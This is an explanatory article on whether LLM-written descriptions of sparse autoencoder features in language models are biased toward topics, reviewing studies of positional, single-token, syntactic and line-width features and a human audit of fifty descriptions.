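# Topical bias in machine-written descriptions of language model features

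## How a language model describes a feature, and what its description can miss

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers try to break these activations into parts that a person can understand. Each part, called a feature, is either a single neuron or a direction in the activations that researchers treat as one unit. A model can have millions of features, far too many for people to describe, so researchers give the work to a second language model, called the explainer. The explainer reads passages on which a feature of the first model, called the subject model, is active and writes a short description of the feature, such as "names of songbirds".

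Such a description can be true of the passages and still miss what the feature does. Liu and Deng's *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) included an example in its January 2026 version, then titled *Beyond Activation Patterns*, but the latest version omits it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini described one feature as scientific terminology and health statistics. The feature's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what it adds to the subject model's computation, suggest that it has the much narrower role of predicting the word "among".

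Both findings could easily be true at once. Health reports contain many phrases like "rates among women over fifty", so a feature that predicts "among" would often be active in them, and GPT-4o-mini may have summarised the feature's passages quite accurately. But switching this feature off to remove health content would probably just make the model write "among" less often.

Liu and Deng argue that descriptions of this kind are often broad summaries of text that happens to occur together, and that the usual procedure assumes every feature has a meaning. A stronger claim is that the explainer itself is biased towards topics, such as law or birds, and so misses features that track grammar, layout, position or the next word. One example can't establish this bias, because the error might be rare. Even if such errors are common, the reason may be that the explainer wasn't given the information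 it needed.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers first tried to describe neurons, but most neurons are active in contexts with little in common. This is probably because a model represents more things than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Many researchers therefore now describe directions that combine many neurons. They find these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the subject model's activations as a few active features out of thousands.

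An SAE has two parts. Its encoder reads the activations x at one layer of the subject model and computes a strength for every feature; its decoder writes the activations back from those strengths. In the notation of Liu and Deng:

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

Here z is the list of feature strengths, x̂ is the reconstruction, the W and b terms are weights that the SAE learns, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, training minimises the reconstruction error together with a penalty on the feature strengths, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. Training doesn't name the features, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one stands for.

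Each feature has one column of weights in the encoder, which determines when the feature is active, and one row in the decoder, which determines what the feature adds to the subject model's activations when active. Liu and Deng stress that these are distinct operations, since a feature may be easy to interpret on one side and opaque on the other. An input-centric description, which is written from passages where the feature is active, covers only the encoder's side.

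### From activations to a description

The procedure goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open-source version for SAE features, and its settings are a good guide to what an explainer is shown.

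1. They collect activations. The subject model reads 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, in stretches of 256 tokens, while the SAE records where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. They select 40 excerpts for each feature. An excerpt is 32 tokens long, and the active tokens can stand anywhere in it.
3. They mark the active tokens and list the strength of each one after the excerpt.
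4. The explainer, in their case Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, reads the 40 excerpts and writes a short description of what they share.
5. Another language model, the scorer, receives the description and fresh passages, and tries to predict from the description where the feature is active.

They put the cost of describing a million features this way at 200 dollars, which explains much of its appeal.

The explainer can write descriptions that are not topical. One of Paulo and colleagues' example features is active in phrases such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with the sense of a return or reversal. This description is at least half grammatical, so any bias towards topics must be a matter of degree.

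The choice of excerpts strongly affects the description. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the passages with the strongest activations, it wrote concise, specific descriptions that fitted those passages but failed on the rest of the feature's range. Random sampling from a wider set gave descriptions that covered more, sometimes at the expense of the strongest cases. Sampling evenly from each tenth of the range of strengths could make descriptions too broad to be informative. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the wording of the prompt, how researchers fine-tune the explainer and the source of the text also affect the description. It also warns that some features follow patterns so specific that activations alone hardly reveal them.

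### What the excerpts leave out

A 32-token excerpt does not show its position in the original 256-token stretch, so the explainer cannot tell whether the active token was the third or the two-hundredth. A feature that is active only near the start of a text will produce 40 excerpts with nothing visible in common, or with some accidental similarity that the explainer may report.

Patterns that need a long run of text have a similar problem. Paulo and colleagues expected their procedure to describe such features poorly and left them for future work. Some features may not reach the explainer at all. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 percent of the features in each layer were never active in the 10 million tokens, which were split into stretches of 256. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, the share was only 5 percent. The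 longer stretches may have helped by giving features more preceding text or later positions, but the kind of text seems to matter at least as much as its length. On the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 percent were never active, even with stretches of 256 tokens.

The excerpts also omit the tokens that a feature promotes. Before the subject model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and a feature can raise some of these scores and lower others. The explainer sees only text that somebody wrote, with some tokens marked. The word after a marked token hints at what the model predicted there, but the writer may have chosen a different word. Researchers can find the promoted tokens by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, a method called vocabulary projection, but the standard procedure doesn't include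 this step.

Bills and colleagues listed this gap among the limitations of their own method, which explained neurons from the input text alone and did not describe their downstream effects. This early form of the worry concerns what the method covers, rather than any bias in GPT-4 toward topics.

Paulo and colleagues give the explainer only passages that activate the feature, and use inactive passages later, when the scorer tests the finished description. The most useful inactive passages to give the explainer would be near misses, texts that closely resemble the active excerpts but don't activate the feature. For example, forty active excerpts about hospitals could come from a feature for hospitals or from a feature for some phrase that hospitals often use. A hospital text that doesn't activate the feature is evidence against the first reading. Randomly chosen inactive passages would help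 less, because few of them would be about hospitals.

### How a scorer tests a description

The oldest score is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced. The scorer reads the description and a passage, then predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Researchers usually run simulation on a mixture of the passages with the strongest activations and passages drawn at random, because running it on hundreds of passages per feature takes too much compute.

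Paulo and colleagues object that this emphasizes the wrong thing. An SAE feature is active in less than 0.01 percent of the relevant contexts, so most of the information about it lies in whether it is active at all. They argue that a good description should work as a classifier that separates active from inactive passages. Two of their scores bear directly on topics.

In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. It doesn't have to identify the token responsible. Paulo and colleagues call detection more forgiving than simulation because a description can score well by naming the right kind of context, even if it gets the token wrong.

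In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. Fuzzing scores track simulation scores more closely than the other scores do. A description that names the right tokens but ignores the context can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, especially when the tokens are common. A purely topical description of a feature that responds to a single word would probably score well on detection and poorly on fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores to see whether a description succeeds for the right reason.

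### Features that a topic does not describe

Four kinds of feature are at issue. The examples here are invented.

- A syntactic feature follows grammatical role or word form, whatever the text is about. It might be active on the participle after "has" or "had", in "has melted" and "had signed" alike, so that recipes and peace treaties both activate it.
- A formatting feature follows layout, such as line breaks, list markers or punctuation. An example would be a feature that is active on the line break before each new item of a bulleted list.
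- A positional feature has an activation that depends on where a token stands in the context. It might be active on the second to the tenth token of every text the model reads.
- An output feature is easier to describe by what it makes the model say next than by the text that activates it. Suppose a feature makes the model write "however". It would be active in film reviews, court opinions and weather reports, wherever a reservation is about to follow, and a reader would have trouble saying what those places share.

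The kinds overlap. Judging by its weights, the "among" feature is an output feature, but it could also count as a syntactic one because "among" is a preposition.

Paulo and colleagues found an output feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The feature has no simple description in terms of its input, although it does correlate with the input, since it is active where words about reputation are likely to come next. To describe that pattern, an explainer would have to reproduce much of the reasoning the subject model used to predict such a word, which gets harder as the subject model becomes more capable. The feature's detection score was 0.6, and guessing would have scored about 0.5 if active and inactive passages were equally common in the test.

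### The bias as a prior over descriptions

The charge against the explainer becomes clearer if one treats it as weighing candidate descriptions by Bayes' rule:

P(description | excerpts) ∝ P(excerpts | description) × P(description)

The term on the left is the probability of a description once the explainer has seen the excerpts, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood, P(excerpts | description), measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active in the excerpts and where it isn't. The prior, P(description), is the probability of the description before the explainer has seen any excerpts. Even if an explainer never does this calculation, the formula is useful because it lets us define "bias" as a prior that gives topical concepts more weight than their real share among features. If four features in five really were topical, a prior of 0.8 for topics would be correct,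 even though it would lead to mistakes about the remaining fifth.

This example uses an invented feature and invented probabilities. The feature is active on the word "that" after verbs of reporting, as in "the witness said that" or "the clerk noted that". The explainer is given five excerpts, which all happen to come from court reports. It has two candidate descriptions, "legal proceedings" and "the word 'that' after a reporting verb", with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. If the feature stood for legal proceedings, it would be active in a given court text with probability 0.9. If the grammatical description were correct, the feature would be active in all five excerpts with certainty.

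| | "Legal proceedings" | "That" after a reporting verb |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of five active court excerpts | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 1 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.472 | 0.200 |
| Probability after five excerpts | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of one inactive court text without "that" | 0.1 | 1 |
| New product | 0.047 | 0.200 |
| Probability after the near miss | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The topical description has a probability of about 0.70, although the grammatical description fits every excerpt better. The explainer then receives one more court text, which does not contain "that" and does not activate the feature. If the topical description were correct, the probability of this result would be only 0.1, so the description's probability falls to about 0.19.

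Each active court excerpt multiplies the odds of the topic by 0.9, while the near miss multiplies them by 0.1, so the single near miss lowers the odds as much as about 22 further active excerpts. With active excerpts alone, the grammatical description becomes more probable than the topic at the fourteenth court excerpt, and after 40, the number that Paulo and colleagues use, the topic's probability is about 0.06. A strong prior therefore does little harm as long as the excerpts are clearly more probable under one description than the other. If the topic predicted each activation with a probability of 0.99, its own probability would still be 0.73 after 40 excerpts.

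The figure of 0.9 is also rather high for the topic. A feature for legal proceedings should also be active on "plaintiff" and "verdict", but the marks given to the explainer show that only "that" is active. An explainer that made full use of the marks would assign the topic a much lower likelihood and might reach the right answer from five excerpts. A wider sample would almost certainly have included a novel or a news story containing "she whispered that", which "legal proceedings" can hardly explain.

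### Evidence, prior and score

A wrong topical description can arise in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

The explainer may lack the evidence it needs. In the invented case it lacks the near miss, for a positional feature it lacks the position, and for an output feature it lacks the list of promoted tokens. The fault then lies with the people who designed the procedure, since even an explainer with no bias would make the same mistake or avoid it only by luck. To test for this, researchers can give the same explainer the missing evidence, with the same instructions, and see whether the description improves.

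The explainer's prior can also outweigh evidence that is present in the excerpts. If so, a different explainer or different instructions should change the description even when the excerpts stay the same. Instructions can themselves favor topics. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for a pattern of "topic, domain, style, intent, or discourse function" and forbids the explainer to look for a trigger token. This is reasonable there because each feature has a single activation for a whole context of 128 tokens, and no one token is responsible for it. The same prompt would produce topical descriptions of almost any ordinary SAE feature, and the fault would lie with the prompt rather than the explainer.

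We cannot tell from the "among" example which of these two happened. GPT-4o-mini received passages with the active tokens highlighted, but no list of promoted tokens. However, if "among" came right after many of the highlighted tokens, the passages contained the clue and GPT-4o-mini missed it.

The score can also be at fault, whatever description the explainer first proposed. Suppose a scorer tests "legal proceedings" by detection on five active court excerpts and five inactive passages drawn at random from the web, none of them about courts. It will sort all ten correctly. With the grammatical description it can do no better, and it might do worse if it makes more mistakes in checking grammar than in recognising a courtroom. If five near misses from court reports replace the random passages, the scorer gets only half of the ten right with the topical description. Fuzzing would probably reveal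 the problem too, because "legal proceedings" gives the scorer no reason to prefer a mark on "that" to a mark on "judge".

Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores as a feedback signal for training explainers and tuning the procedure, and they rely on low scores to filter out bad descriptions. If a score can't distinguish a topic from the grammatical pattern behind it, training on that score won't push the explainer toward describing the pattern. Filtering removes the features whose descriptions scored low. If those are mostly positional and output features, the remaining descriptions will make the subject model look more topical than it is, even if the explainer is unbiased.

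## Statistical surveys of positional, single-token and syntactic features

A bias towards topics can do much harm only if many features have no topic. Researchers can look for such features without an explainer, by measuring how activation varies with a token's position, its identity or the grammar around it. Counting these features puts an upper limit on how many descriptions the bias could make wrong, though it doesn't show whether explainers do describe them wrongly. If one feature in a thousand is positional, an explainer that misdescribed every positional feature would get only one description in a thousand wrong for that reason. These measurements miss most output features, so researchers estimate their share by reading features by hand and by analysing weights.

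### Position in the text

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. While they were looking for neurons that are never active, they noticed some that were active only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text was about. To find more, they computed the mutual information between a token's position and whether a neuron is active there. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if the two are independent:

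I(act, pos) = (1/T) Σ [ f_pos log(f_pos / f) + (1 − f_pos) log((1 − f_pos) / (1 − f)) ]

The sum runs over all T positions. f_pos is how often the neuron is active at position pos, and f is how often it is active overall. Here is the calculation for an invented neuron in a four-token context, using natural logarithms.

| Position | How often active | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.794 |
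| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.286 |

Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05, a fairly low threshold for a neuron that is often active. A neuron active 30 percent of the time at every position would score zero. One that is active on 45 percent of tokens in the first half of a text and 15 percent in the second half scores 0.055, although the content of the text must still determine most of its activations.

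They used texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of code. The variety matters because content can also depend on position. For example, a neuron for article titles would be most active at the start of Wikipedia pages but would probably not show the same pattern in code.

Voita and colleagues found some neurons that depend on position alone. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off over regular ranges of positions, and all ten are needed to cover the whole context. Models with 6.7 billion or more parameters have no such oscillating neurons. Their positional neurons follow broader patterns, such as being active only before or after a certain point, and Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on absolute position.

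They also report that what the strongly positional neurons add to the model's activations doesn't seem to correspond to any meaningful set of next tokens. A vocabulary projection would therefore probably not help correct a bad description of such a neuron.

In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, applied the same measure to SAE features in GPT-2. It found more positional features in early layers than in late ones, but they made up less than 0.1 percent of the features in every layer. In an SAE with 131,000 features, a size EleutherAI used in the same work, that is at most about 130 per layer.

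This count is probably too low. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the feature is active, and that uncertainty is small for a rarely active feature. The invented feature from the previous section, which is active on exactly the second to the tenth token of every text, depends entirely on position. Yet it scores only 0.050 in GPT-2's context of 1,024 tokens, and in OPT's context of 2,048 tokens it would score 0.028 and fall below the 0.05 threshold. Any feature that is active on fewer than about nine tokens in a thousand scores below 0.05 however strongly it depends on position, and most SAE features are much rarer than that. EleutherAI plotted its counts at several thresholds, with 0.05 as the reference value from Voita and colleagues, and a lower threshold reduces the problem. Dividing each score by the highest score possible for a feature that rare would be a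 better solution.

The input to GPT-2 small's first layer allows a more direct check, because one can compute every possible activation there. Each is the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position. In an SAE trained on these sums, about 50 of the 24,576 features (0.2 percent) are positional, and each responds mostly to a range of neighbouring positions. This count is based on a feature's average activation at its strongest position, a different criterion from EleutherAI's, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but both are small.

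Positional features can make up a larger share of the features a researcher sees than of the SAE as a whole. This SAE was trained on texts of 128 tokens, and if its 50 or so positional features together cover all 128 positions, at least one is active on every token. A researcher who lists the features active on a particular word would then find a positional feature nearly every time, even though only one feature in 500 is positional.

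The same SAE also goes wrong outside the range of token positions it was trained on. Late in a longer text, a feature for arrows such as "->" activates on the word fragment "leep". An explainer given this excerpt would be trying to explain an artefact.

### Why GPT-2 may be a poor guide

GPT-2 and OPT use absolute position embeddings, which add a vector for each token's position directly to the activations. An SAE must use some features to represent position if it is to reconstruct those activations. Most newer models instead use rotary embeddings, which add nothing to the activations. They rotate the query and key vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on each token's position, so that attention responds to the distance between two tokens.

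Positional features probably don't disappear entirely under this design. Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model with no position encoding, and it developed many strongly positional neurons. It lacked only the oscillating kind, which indicates absolute position fairly accurately. Even with position embeddings, oscillating neurons appeared only late in training, in a model trained for 300,000 batches but not in those trained for 50,000 or 150,000. The breakdown beyond the SAE's training length also seems to be absent in SAEs for Pythia, a family of open models with rotary embeddings.

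So GPT-2's figure could be too high or too low for newer models. They may have fewer features for absolute position and more for position relative to something in the text, such as the last line break. A survey of absolute position would not count these relative features.

### Single tokens

Voita and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. They counted a neuron if only one to five tokens can activate it, it is active at least 95 percent of the times those tokens occur, and those tokens account for at least 95 percent of its activations. In the largest OPT model, they searched the first half of the network and found 5,351 such neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space.

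The "weather" neuron is a token detector that activates on the word "weather" but not on "rain" or "forecast". An explainer would probably label it "weather", which would mislead readers into thinking it detects the topic. The neuron promotes "patterns" and "conditions", words that tend to follow "weather", and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80 percent of the token detectors also suppress the tokens that activate them.

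EleutherAI tested more strictly whether context matters, using a random sample of 1,000 SAE features from GPT-2's odd-numbered layers. It kept only the features that had at most twenty distinct tokens among the top 80 percent of their activations. For each of those tokens, it made two scrambled sentences by combining the token with 19 others drawn at random from the vocabulary, and measured how many of the sentences activated the feature. In these sentences, a feature for the word "plaintiff" should activate on it every time, whereas a feature for the subject of law should do so much less reliably or not at all.

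A substantial portion of features in early layers passed. The test is lenient in that any activation above zero counts, even if the feature activates far more strongly in ordinary prose. But it also rejects features that need only a little grammar around their token, along with the topical ones. EleutherAI also searched for features that depend on the preceding token, with a limit of twenty distinct preceding tokens, and found only a handful.

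Single-token features are therefore far more common than positional ones, at least in GPT-2's early layers, so a bias towards topics could affect more of them. They should also be easier to describe, because the same few words are marked in all forty excerpts. If the explainer still writes "legal proceedings", the cause is its prior or its instructions. EleutherAI suggested filtering out both single-token and positional features before they reach the explainer. A list of tokens is already a good description of a feature that passes the scrambled-sentence test.

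### Syntax

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary SAEs tend to recover shallow, local patterns, such as "The" at the start of a sentence or the full stop at its end, and miss the meaning of the passage. It attributes this to training that treats each token separately and ignores the order of the text. If this is right and published descriptions are still mostly topical, the descriptions as a whole do not accurately reflect the features.

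Their remedy relies on the observation that the subject of a text changes slowly while its grammar changes from word to word. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, but a feature for plural nouns should come and go. They therefore divide the SAE's features into a slow group, with 20 percent of the features, and a group for everything else. Training scores the SAE on two reconstructions of the activations, one from the slow group alone and one from all the features together, so the remaining features learn to supply what the slow group misses. A further term acts only on the slow group:

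L_contr = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(s(z_i, z′_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(z_i, z′_j)) ] + the same term with z and z′ exchanged

Here z_i is the list of slow-feature strengths at a token of text i, z′_i is the same list for the token before it, s is cosine similarity (how closely two lists point in the same direction), and N is the number of texts in the batch. The term is small if neighbouring tokens of one text have similar slow features and tokens of different texts do not. Without the comparison between texts, the SAE could make the term small by using features that never change.

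Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B against two ordinary kinds of SAE. They trained simple classifiers on the SAE features at each token of a set of exam questions to predict the subject of the question, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. The new SAEs did much better than the ordinary ones on the first two tasks and about as well on the third. In Pythia-160m, replacing the contrastive term with a plain penalty on change between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy by 0.07 for the subject and 0.10 for the question, but hardly changed it for part of speech.

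The slow features also change more smoothly across tokens than the rest, as intended. On a measure of how sharply feature activations change between neighbouring tokens, where lower is smoother, the slow group in Gemma 2 2B scored 0.10 and the rest 0.15. The corresponding groups in a Matryoshka SAE, which has the same division but no contrastive term, scored 0.15 and 0.12 respectively.

These results are good evidence that ordinary SAEs make the subject of a text harder to read off than necessary. They are much weaker evidence about the share of syntactic features, because a classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how many features are of each kind. Slow and topical are also different properties. A feature for "plaintiff" is local and topical, while a feature that stays active throughout a bulleted list is slow and concerns formatting. Bhalla and colleagues rely largely on examples from public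 SAEs for their claim that shallow features predominate.

Their examples are also weak evidence against a strong topical bias. The wording comes at least partly from Neuronpedia, a public site where most descriptions are machine-written, so an explainer probably wrote phrases like "Sentence endings or periods". The description scores in the same work don't obviously favor topical descriptions either. With Llama 3.3 70B as explainer and scorer, the average score was 0.83 for all three kinds of SAE in Gemma 2 2B, and in Pythia-160m the new SAEs scored slightly lower than the ordinary ones (0.81 against 0.83 and 0.85). However, these scores are averages over whole SAEs, so they might hide a preference between two descriptions of the same feature.

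A more direct way to find syntactic features is to change a sentence's grammar but keep its topic the same. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this in *LinguaLens* for 145 linguistic phenomena from textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each phenomenon, they wrote 50 sentences that contain it and 50 minimally edited versions that don't, for example by replacing "is eaten" with "eats" to remove the passive. A feature for the topic of eating should respond to both versions, so the pair helps distinguish it from a feature for the passive. Explainers usually lack near misses like these edited sentences.

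They ran the pairs through SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and computed two probabilities for each feature. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the phenomenon switches the feature on, given that it was off. Necessity is the probability that removing the phenomenon switches the feature off, given that it was on. The harmonic mean of the two is high only if both are high. It averaged 0.82 for the features they selected for English syntax and 0.75 for those they selected for English morphology (the forms of words, such as plurals and past tenses). Features for morphology and basic syntax were most prominent in layers 0 to 2, and those for more complex constructions in layers 3 to 8.

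The selection makes these averages hard to interpret. Jing and colleagues ranked tens of thousands of features per layer and passed the top ten to GPT-4o, which chose the ones that seemed to fit. With only 50 pairs per phenomenon, some features will have ranked highly by luck, and the reported scores seem to come from the same pairs used for the ranking. The method also relies again on a language model's judgement, although GPT-4o didn't have to write a description from scratch. The result is convincing evidence that syntactic features exist in a fairly modern model, but it doesn't show what share of all features are syntactic, because the search was for the best match to each phenomenon.

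A feature that responds to a grammatical form may also have little effect on whether the model produces it. When Jing and colleagues increased the activation of features for linking verbs (such as "is" and "seems"), GPT-4o judged the verbs more prominent in 52 percent of outputs, against 24 percent for randomly chosen features. Switching the features off reduced the verbs' prominence in 48 percent of outputs, against 40 percent for the random ones. The differences were smaller still for the past tense. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that more SAE features in Pythia-70m mark plural nouns than affect verb form when altered. "Plural nouns" could therefore be an accurate input-centric description of a feature with no visible role in verb agreement.

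### Line breaks

The most detailed study of a formatting task concerns text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings. To continue such a text, a model must work out how many characters the current line has, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from a range of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged each feature's activation at every character count, using a dictionary of 10 million features from a method related to the SAE.

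The activations of ten features rose and fell smoothly with the number of characters since the last line break. One feature was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider further along the line. Other features responded to the approaching end of the line, whatever its width. A third group was active only if the next word would be too long to fit, and made the model more likely to write a line break instead. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the character count by deleting the part of the activations that carries it. Predictions then became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere.

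The ten counting features would probably look like noise in a survey of absolute position, because a position 40 characters into a line can be anywhere in a document. An explainer would also have difficulty identifying them. A 32-token excerpt holds about 130 characters, so the last line break will often be visible, but the explainer would have to count characters in many excerpts and notice that the totals agree. Writing a description such as "words in legal documents" is much less work.

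T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes similar features in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and ranked features by how much their average activation varied along the line. One Llama feature peaks near character 62 and one Gemma feature near character 69. In each model, the peaks of the top twenty features are spread over almost the whole line. GPT-2 was again unusual. Its largest version predicted only 19.7 percent of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8 percent for the much smaller Pythia-410m, and its position features were less clean.

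Unlike the other surveys of position, T-Tech's compared features with their published descriptions. T-Tech found that the descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position, though it gives no count. Some of these descriptions may be accurate for ordinary web text, where a paragraph is usually one long line and the features could be responding to something other than position. Checking them would mean testing whether each description holds in excerpts from text both with and without fixed line widths.

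## Human checks of descriptions and of the scores they receive

T-Tech found published descriptions that missed a feature's role, but did not report how many. To estimate how often this happens, people have to investigate features one at a time and judge each description against what they find. Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the Fall 2025 cohort of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), did this for 50 features and posted the results on the online forum LessWrong. They also had experts write descriptions and scored these in the usual way. The results cast doubt on both the machine-written descriptions and the scores.

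### An audit of fifty descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne studied the first 50 features of a public SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The SAE has about 16,000 features. The excerpts came from Delphi, software released by Paulo and colleagues, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions. Parkhamchuk and Payne also obtained a human description of each of the 50 features for comparison.

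A description had to cover most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two short sentences, stay accurate on edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and state any clear effect the feature has on the output. Nineteen of the 50 descriptions (38 percent) failed at least one of these criteria.

| Fault | Descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Feature 20: long lists of tokens that miss a pattern of paragraph breaks |
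| Does not say that the feature concerns output | 7 | Feature 11: describes the input, although the feature anticipates a word related to applications |
| False | 2 | Feature 36: "short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Feature 44: 89 words where the human version took 14 |

Feature 11 is an output feature. The human investigator concluded that it predicts a next token related to applications, while Delphi's description covered only the text on which the feature is active. Delphi doesn't show the explainer the tokens a feature promotes, so even an unbiased explainer would probably have made this mistake.

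It is debatable whether "mistake" is the right word. Delphi's description of feature 11 predicts fairly well where the feature is active, but it fails the audit because the last criterion also requires the effect on output. Excluding the seven failures of this kind, 12 of the 50 descriptions (24 percent) have some other fault. Someone who only wants to find texts about a subject could reasonably use this lower figure, but the figure that includes the seven is more relevant to someone who plans to switch a feature off.

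For feature 36, by contrast, the excerpts did contain the evidence. The marked tokens end in "u", but the explainer described them as short substrings. This description is more vague than false. Almost every text contains short substrings, so a scorer could hardly use it to tell active passages from inactive ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the error to the difficulty current models have with letter patterns when given only a few examples. A language model receives each token as a single unit, so it has no direct access to the spelling.

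Haiku seems to have given the correct description very little prior weight. This is a bias against spelling patterns rather than in favor of topics. An explainer with a strong preference for topics might have written about Romanian surnames or Japanese place names, where a final "u" is common.

With only 50 features, the percentages are rough. An SAE's features are in no meaningful order, so the first 50 are plausibly as good as a random sample. If so, the 95 percent interval for the overall failure rate is about 26 to 52 percent. Seven of the 50 were output features that the description didn't identify as such, and the interval for the rate of these is about 7 to 26 percent. Layer 20 is also close to where the model produces its next token, so output features may well be more common there than in the model as a whole.

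Uncertainty in the judgements themselves is harder to express as an interval. Parkhamchuk and Payne report no blinding, and a judge who knows which description came from the software may read it less charitably. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that describes both sides of a feature. Two annotators rated 40 features without seeing the agent's scores or each other's ratings, and 92.5 percent of their ratings were within one point of each other. A similar check on the audit would take little work and would help a good deal, particularly for faults such as "too broad", where reasonable people could disagree.

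### Errors in the opposite direction

Some errors in the audit replace a topic with grammar. Feature 6 responds to nouns related to television, but Delphi attributed its activation to the preposition "on", possibly because of the phrase "on television". If explainers had a uniform bias towards topics, their errors should mostly go the other way, replacing grammar, layout or spelling with a topic.

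Feature 44 supports the same conclusion. Delphi's 89-word description listed markers for days of the week and tokens from time ranges, whereas the human description was more topical, covering temporal information in formal announcements of events. For feature 20, the explainer missed a formatting pattern, but it listed tokens instead of naming a subject.

The sample descriptions in the paper by Paulo and colleagues are also mostly phrased in grammatical terms. Paulo and colleagues chose four tokens from one sentence of their training text and picked active features at random from several layers. All eight resulting descriptions mention a part of speech. One reads "A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue", another concerns feminine pronouns, and a third concerns verbs of necessity or ability. Even a description about online accounts and transactions begins with "Verb phrases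 or nouns".

This habit can produce errors of its own. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B is active in descriptions of food, often with a mention of leftovers. The explainer produced a grammatical description when given excerpts drawn at random from the feature's whole activation range, about tokens next to prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That description scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing. The same explainer identified food as the topic when it was given the excerpts that activated the feature most strongly, and both scores rose to 0.89.

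The instructions may contribute to the grammatical style. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer in their prompt that it is investigating patterns in language, and they draw its attention to specially marked words, so a part of speech is a natural answer. These examples also come from only two explainers, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which may not be typical.

These examples don't fit a general rule that explainers describe topics and leave out grammar, but there could still be a bias towards topics in particular cases. "Nouns denoting sports" is a topical description with a grammatical word in front. The audit also didn't sort its failures by whether the description named a topic, so several of the seven descriptions with the wrong breadth could be too topical.

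### Experts, an agent and Delphi on 27 features

Parkhamchuk and Payne next tried to fix the faults with an agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps. Their agent, which also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could read excerpts from across a feature's range of strengths and the list of promoted tokens, and it could steer the subject model. It could also write its own test sentences, including near misses. For example, for a feature that seemed to concern recorded evidence, it wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate the feature.

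The agent did better than Delphi in runs on features that Delphi had described badly. It identified the television nouns of feature 6 and the paragraph breaks of feature 20. It cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times the cost that Paulo and colleagues give for their procedure.

Researchers with interpretability experience then wrote their own descriptions, using prompt tests and steering on Neuronpedia. Parkhamchuk and Payne could compare the scores of all three methods for 27 features, given here in percent.

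| | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0 | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| Fuzzing | 58.9 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Embedding | 85.9 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Average of the three | 67.6 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Features on which the method scored best | 1 | 13 | 13 |

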